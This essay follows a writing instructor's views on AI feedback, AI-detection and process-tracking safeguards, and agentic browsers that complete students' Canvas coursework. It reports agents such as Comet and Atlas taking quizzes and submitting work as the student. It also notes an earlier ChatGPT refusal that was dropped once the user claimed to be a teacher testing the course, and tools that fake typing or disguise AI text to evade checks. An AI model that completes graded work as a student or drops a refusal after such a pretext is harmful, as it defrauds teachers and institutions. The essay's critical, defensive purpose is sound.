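Each of the 48 chapters in *Bad Ideas* starts from a misconception and replaces it with what the editors call a generative idea. In the introduction, Mills and her four co-editors return to her earlier defence of the essay, adding that people did not stop walking when cars arrived. They invited the contributors to disagree with one another, and the chapter after Sperber's argues against AI feedback.

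Its author, Shane Wood, a writing scholar at the University of Central Florida, argues that good feedback depends on knowing the writer and what they are trying to do. A teacher's comment continues a relationship from the classroom, while a text generator only imitates a reader. Wood quotes John Warner, who wrote in 2024 that AI cannot give meaningful feedback because it cannot "think, feel, or communicate with intention". By the same reasoning, AI cannot serve as a peer reviewer, because it has no experience of reading to report.

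Wood concedes that people also write generic comments. In 1982 Nancy Sommers found that most teachers' comments could have been moved from one student's paper to another's. Wood says teachers should slow down, which is good advice but hard to follow with several full classes. Sperber also starts from teachers' lack of time, and observes that many students get no comments on their drafts at all.

Mills accepts most of Wood's premise. She tells students that AI feedback will never be enough because chatbots "never experience our writing", and she remembers her college professor's page-and-a-half letters about her stories as a form of relationship. Unlike Wood, she thinks a comment with no real reader behind it can still help a student think, provided the student judges it and then takes the draft to people.

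That demands a lot of the student's judgement. Dani Nyikos, who wrote another chapter with Kristi McDuffie, repeatedly saw students' arguments become broader after they took AI advice, although the course had taught them to be specific. Nyikos and McDuffie responded by narrowing what students asked the AI to do. For example, students asked it to summarise their essay, and an inaccurate summary suggested that the draft might not be making its point. Students know what they meant to say, so they can judge a summary more easily than general advice about a thesis.

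Other educators reject generative AI altogether, some of them in an open letter. Mills's textbook presents their view fairly and supports a student's right to refuse. She argues for using AI anyway because it will be part of work and daily life, so people need to understand it. This justifies teaching about AI but does not show that students need AI comments on their essays. PAIRR's opt-out is therefore more than a courtesy, since the case for requiring the AI step is unproven on both ethical and educational grounds.

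The MLA's 2026 Statement on AI and Assessment warns against handing assessment to machines. PAIRR can be consistent with this because the AI comments come before revision and carry no grade, and teachers still read and assess the work. MyEssayFeedback gives automatic credit for participation, not quality. PAIRR is harder to reconcile with the task force's 2024 advice against tailored AI feedback. The best defence is that PAIRR adds AI feedback to human comments and teaches students to question it. That defence would not apply to a college that kept the AI step and dropped the human ones to save money, which Mills cannot prevent.

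### Mills's own use of AI

Mills holds her public writing to a stricter standard than much of her other work. She wants the words and ideas to be hers, and finds AI mostly gets in the way early on, except for transcribing her speech and sorting the transcript into bullet points. She uses it for feedback, for grammar suggestions and to talk through ideas aloud while exercising, but does not ask it for rewrites. She has also asked a chatbot to help create sample arguments for a final exam. She marked the template phrases in her textbook that came from ChatGPT with asterisks and described the prompt.

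Changing material from one format to another is less clear-cut. Mills once had AI turn her material into a slide deck. She expected it to represent her ideas, but could not tell what some slides meant or how she would talk through them. She rebuilt the deck herself, because choosing the quotations and titles was how she worked out what to say.

Mills feels uneasy about writing that mixes human and AI work, even when colleagues disclose it. Lance Eaton, her co-author on open education, has published posts based on interviews that an AI conducted with him. Mills appreciates the openness, but she wonders as she reads whether the writer came up with a phrase or an AI suggested it and the writer found it reasonable. She would like labels that show how much AI a writer used and for what.

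## Academic integrity and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Mills has similar doubts when she reads her students' essays, where a wrong guess does more damage. She may accuse a student who wrote every word, or give credit for work a student didn't do. In 2023 she worried most about false accusations. That April, in *Rethinking Writing for Assessment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Mills, 2023), she told an online symposium that AI detection was "not reliable" and that a false positive could become a false accusation. The day before, she had run the Bill of Rights through the detector GPTZero, which labelled it "likely AI".

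Turnitin had recently added AI detection to its software. The company claimed that it flagged fewer than 1 in 100 human-written papers by mistake, but had published no data to support this. Even at that rate, a college that checked 10,000 honest essays might wrongly flag nearly 100. Turnitin advised students to protect themselves by making their own voice clear in their writing. Mills asked whether it was fair to make students prove they were human, and how they would know what that involved.

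Her later view had begun to form in the same talk. She suggested that teachers mention detection as a deterrent, since future software might catch text that went unnoticed in 2023. She also pointed out that some students wanted detectors so that classmates who cheated would not have an advantage. Over the next three years, she changed her view of how much checking a course needed.

### Tracking how students write

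In *Approaches to AI and Academic Integrity*, Mills (2025) told teachers at a northern California college that she still concentrated on supportive teaching but did not find it "adequate". This was a concession, because her 2023 *Chronicle* essay had relied mainly on motivating students. She quoted Tricia Bertram Gallant, an academic integrity specialist at the University of California, San Diego, who argues that trusting students not to cheat is unfair to those who never do.

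Teachers could not rely on their own judgement either. Mills showed a plain, slightly clumsy summary that ChatGPT had written of a magazine article about children and gender. Most people at her earlier workshops had thought a person wrote it, and Turnitin had scored it 0% AI. Even so, she thought Turnitin was ahead of its competitors, citing a 2025 study in which it identified AI text even after editing and paraphrasing. She answered "Maybe" on a slide about whether detectors are biased against people still learning English.

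Her main addition was process tracking, or recording how a student wrote a document. At first her students kept their essays in Google Docs that she could edit, and a browser extension showed her how long they had worked and whether they had pasted in large blocks of text. Asking students for edit access had always seemed intrusive to her. In early 2025 she was switching to Grammarly Authorship, which produces a report that labels text by source and that the student sees first. A student who dictated a paragraph into another app can then explain why it appears as pasted text.

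Mills looks mainly at the time a student spent writing and does not require a replay of every keystroke. She tells students to think of tracking as a more flexible version of writing in class, and offers an alternative to anyone who objects. But students can retype AI text by hand, and free programs will type it into a document slowly, with fake corrections. Mills argues, plausibly but without figures, that the effort and risk of faking the record still make cheating much less likely.

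### Layers with holes in them

Mills credits her overall approach to the academic integrity researcher Phillip Dawson, who compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack lets less through. Dawson and his colleagues call AI misuse a "wicked problem", meaning it has no correct solution, only better and worse ones. In *Teaching with Writing in an Age of AI*, Mills (2026) arranged her layers of safeguards from those that make students want to do the work to those that check whether they did it.

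| Layer | Examples from Mills's talks | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating teaching | A stated purpose for each assignment, choice of topic, credit for drafts and revision | Some students take the shortcut anyway |
| Guidance and clear rules | AI allowed for feedback on writing, but not for ideas or text | No rule covers every possible use |
| Work beyond the essay | Comments in the margins of readings, video posts, slides, zines | Free software can fake audio and video |
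| Process tracking | A choice of two tracking apps, a shared Google Doc, or a recorded reflection or meeting | Students can retype AI text or use software that imitates typing |
| Supervision and restrictions | Writing in class, testing centres, browsers that block other programs | Some students cannot attend, and others have a second device |
| AI detection | A result that may lead to a conversation | Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and other software disguises AI text |

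The cheese comparison works best if the layers have holes in different places. A determined student may get through them all, since someone willing to install a program that imitates typing will probably also use one that disguises AI text. The layers will probably work better on a student who panics an hour before a deadline. Mills promises only less misuse and more learning.

Mills described one case on the Online Learning Podcast (2025). A student had submitted an essay, and both the process record and the detector indicated that it was AI-written. She met him and offered to talk through his own ideas and help him connect with the assignment. In her syllabus, she tells students that she won't entirely trust a detector and may ask to meet them if there is a question about their work.

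On the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast in July 2026, Mills said she was very confident that most of her students had done their own work that semester, but was still unsure about a couple of them. She had given them the benefit of the doubt and wished she could be more certain. She added that some student uses AI against her instructions every semester, and that she reminds herself her suspicions about an essay might be wrong.

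Some educators would drop AI detection. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter in an online textbook, calls detectors useful but imperfect, and cites a 2026 paper in which Mark Bassett argues that they are too opaque for a fair academic integrity process. In August, MIT (2026) published a report on AI in teaching, which a committee of students, faculty and staff had worked on for five months. Illingworth (2026) reports in *Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It* that the committee recommended against relying on detectors because they start a contest with software that disguises AI text. The committee also warned that detectors may misjudge neurodivergent students and people writing in a second language.

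Mills's use of detectors avoids automatic punishment, which answers part of this criticism. But a student whose teacher asks for a meeting after a false alarm is still under suspicion, however kindly the teacher handles it. Her case for detection depends on the teacher using the meeting to find out what happened, and a teacher with 150 students may not have time for that.

### What an agent does in Canvas

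All these methods depend on the student at least opening the assignment. An AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, can do even that for the student. In an agentic browser, a chatbot can read the page, click, fill in forms and move to other pages until it finishes a task. A student who has logged in to Canvas can ask the agent to complete the work due that day. It finds the assignments, reads the teacher's materials, writes a discussion post or chooses quiz answers, and submits the work.

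Jason Johnston, who co-hosts the Online Learning Podcast and works at the University of Tennessee, showed about 25 colleagues a video of Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet completed a course module, including a quiz, a discussion and an assignment, from a prompt of about three sentences. It also emailed the professor a question about the material.

Perplexity made Comet free to students in 2025 and advertised it as a way to get schoolwork done. Mills tried it in a free Canvas account that contained no student data. That October, she reported in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it "jumped right into completing quizzes". Other educators had been posting similar demonstrations for months, but she wrote the essay because few teachers seemed to have noticed.

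Some colleagues thought better course design was the answer. Mills agreed that it would help, but saw a limit she had not addressed in her earlier advice. A student who has an agent do the homework may never learn what the assignment was, so making it more interesting would not help. She expected an agent could finish much of her own online writing course, despite its personal topics, margin comments and step-by-step assignments. About 40% of that course is low-stakes steps that earn full credit on completion. Mills designed them to spare students a last-minute panic over a polished essay, but an agent could earn those points very easily.

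Moving the work into a classroom would exclude some of the students community colleges exist to serve. In 2023, 57% of California community college course offerings were fully online. Many people take these courses because they have jobs or children, and some disabled students learn better online. Mills repeated the point in 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework*, saying that if online courses lose their credibility, "you've just ruined the investment" of students who cannot come to campus.

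One online instructor with the same concern drew a harsher conclusion in a comment on the October essay, writing that if colleges keep charging for courses that AI can complete, some students will end up with debts and a worthless degree. Keeping online courses open protects access only if the credits retain their value.

### Who could stop the agents

Mills wanted companies to act first. AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work inside a student's account on Canvas or another learning management system, and to offer coaching instead. They could also make agents identify themselves, so that websites could admit or block them. The companies that run learning management systems could block agents that identify themselves, and could look for patterns of activity that reveal the others. Colleges could block known agentic browsers on their own networks, though Mills's Canvas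 administrator pointed out that students don't have to use the college's wifi.

Mills admitted that after months of asking she still didn't know what was technically possible. The online instructor doubted that Canvas could identify an agent, because a website may be unable to distinguish software that controls the mouse and keyboard from a person. Unnatural cursor movements might provide a clue, but hardly enough to justify refusing a login. This is a serious problem for a learning management system acting alone, but less of one for Mills's preferred solution, since the company that makes an agent knows it is an agent.

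But not every maker will cooperate. The same instructor predicted that if the big companies blocked coursework, others would build cheating services on open models. In 2025 Mills hoped that students running their own agents would remain rare because it took some expertise. That November, Watkins (2026) wrote in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience* that anyone could now build a cheating tool by describing it to an AI, and gave a product called Silent Student as an example.

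In MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), an interview with two members of its AI task force, Mills said students would still find ways to cheat under her proposal, but companies "shouldn't just make academic fraud easy and cheap" and leave teachers to deal with the results. Fewer students will probably bother if they have to look for an obscure tool, pay for it and trust it with a college password. This deterrent weakens as the tools become easier to make.

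Companies also have little reason to help. *AI "agents," man*, by Cognitive Resonance, a consultancy critical of AI hype, called their incentives "nonexistent" while colleges rush to adopt AI. The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* reported that Perplexity was paying people $20 for each American student they persuaded to download Comet.

Mills hoped publicity would put pressure on companies. She noted that Google had paused a "Homework help" button in its Chrome browser after *The Washington Post* covered teachers' complaints, although a reader replied that Google had only moved it to a less obvious menu. Johnston suggested that colleges could apply stronger pressure by considering a company's record on agents before renewing their multimillion-dollar contracts for learning management systems. This might influence Instructure, which owns Canvas,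 but it would not influence Perplexity.

Colleges could instead change how they assess students, which would not require companies' help. Bertram Gallant has suggested leaving everyday online work unsecured and adding periodic supervised assessments, an idea related to the "two-lane" approach from Australia. Mills thinks colleges may have to do this, but wants them to first try the measures that need companies' help, because some students cannot reach a testing centre. She also accepts that colleges should study whether online supervision can work without invading privacy or treating some groups unfairly.

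Some colleges already use lockdown browsers, which prevent students from opening other programs during a quiz. These seem to keep agents out, but students can still consult a phone, and Mills dislikes the mistrust that the word "lockdown" conveys. Waiting for companies to act is also a problem, because each semester more students receive credit that nobody can confirm they earned.

### The MLA statement on agents

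Mills took the issue to the MLA's Task Force on AI in Research and Teaching, the successor to the joint task force she had served on. In spring 2025 the MLA had surveyed its members about AI and received 637 responses. Just over half of those who answered a question about their own AI use said they did not use it at all. When asked which causes the MLA should take up in public, 90.5% chose the continuing value of human reading and writing, human feedback, and teachers of writing, literature and language. Authors' control over the use of their work to train AI came next, at 71%, followed by AI's environmental impact, at 57%.

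The top result is less striking than it looks, because the respondents were language and literature teachers saying whether their association should promote their own field. The survey had no question about agents; Mills and her colleagues made that connection themselves, when they saw browsers completing assignments and judged that enthusiasts and sceptics could "speak with one voice" against it. This was a sensible choice of cause, given how much the members otherwise disagreed about AI.

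The task force drafted the Statement on Educational Technologies and AI Agents, and the MLA's Executive Council issued it in October 2025. It calls for faculty to take full part in decisions about AI in education and for institutions to have the "ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". Mills later described it as an appeal to lawmakers as well as to AI and educational technology companies. Her fellow member Matthew Kirschenbaum had the broader aim of slowing the transfer of universities' central work to outside vendors, and he urged faculty to join the committees that sign technology contracts.

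Academic Freedom on the Line's *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue* addressed that side of the statement, arguing that people who treat AI as inevitable may skip the deliberation that academic freedom requires. Both task force members said educators had responded warmly.

The statement warns of a closed loop in which AI helps generate the assignment, an agent submits AI-written work for the student, and software evaluates it. Downes (2025), who had praised Mills's first textbook, was less alarmed. He replied that such a loop would isolate the human contribution at each step. If AI did all the "busy-work", he argued, any remaining differences between cases would come from people and would probably be a good basis for grades.

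The idea is interesting, but two runs of the same model can also differ by chance, and a student who pays for a better model may get a better essay. A teacher would still need to know which differences came from the student. Much of what Downes calls busy-work is practice for a beginning writer.

### Assessment and disclosure

In 2026 the MLA turned to teachers' own methods. *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* explains the association's statement against handing assessment to machines and announces a longer working paper, "Designing Assessment for Motivation and Accountability". The MLA's AI and Pedagogy Working Group had spent eight months on resources for teachers whose established assignments no longer worked. One part of its framework encourages transparency and engagement, and the other provides clear guardrails and accountability.

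Mills had subtitled her January 2026 talk "Supporting motivation and setting up guardrails". The framework is close to the position she had reached by then, though the MLA credits the project to the working group. The framework also gives institutional support to teachers who want to check students' work while still trying to interest them in it.

In *Let's Be Transparent with Students About Faculty AI Use*, a 2026 post by five task force members and one working group member, Mills, Byrd and colleagues called on faculty to be open about their own use of AI. The post extended to teachers a rule Mills had drafted in August 2022, which required students to disclose AI text. She had told the Online Learning Podcast that she tries to be transparent about when she uses AI, and that it was time to show students a full record of her own writing process, since she asks them for theirs. Illingworth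 reported that MIT's committee similarly recommended that instructors tell students when they have used AI to grade, give feedback or create assignments.

### What the companies have done

When OpenAI released its agentic browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, Mills asked it to take a Canvas quiz on sentence fragments from *How Arguments Work*. Atlas refused, saying this "would count as academic dishonesty", and offered to help her study instead. This early result was encouraging for Mills. It was almost exactly what she had been asking for, and it showed that a company could build such a refusal into an agent.

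The refusal was not reliable. By January 2026 her slides included one titled "ChatGPT Atlas takes a quiz as a student". Johnston had seen something similar with earlier versions of ChatGPT. One refused to do coursework until he explained that he was a teacher testing the course, while a later one did the work without objecting.

OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists support for account logins among the improvements and does not mention coursework.

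When a user, Yun Moh, asked Instructure to block agents from logging in as students, the company marked the request "Will not consider". After Mills publicised this, Melissa Lobel of Canvas replied that the company was thinking about the problem and discussing it with OpenAI, with which it had announced a partnership.

In 2026 a developer released a new agent called Einstein, saying he wanted to alert educators. In one journalist's test, it finished a free online statistics course in under an hour with a perfect score. Instructure later announced its own agent, promising that it would take over time-consuming tasks of "low educational value" without specifying which ones.

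Mills connects this dispute to her broader view that people should be able to tell whether a text, a video or an action on a website comes from a person or a machine. She thinks society can require companies to make this possible. In July 2026 she said the course of AI is "not all inevitable", because people are deciding now how these systems work. She wanted educators to be more assertive about what they need, and companies to design agents that don't enter a course and claim to be a student taking a quiz.

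Mills cited Amazon, which had won a ruling against Perplexity, "just for the moment", that it did not have to admit AI agents to its site. She asked why online courses couldn't keep them out too. But Amazon went to court because it wanted the agents gone. A similar ruling would help teachers only if Instructure, which owns Canvas, chose to use it, or if the colleges that pay Instructure insisted.
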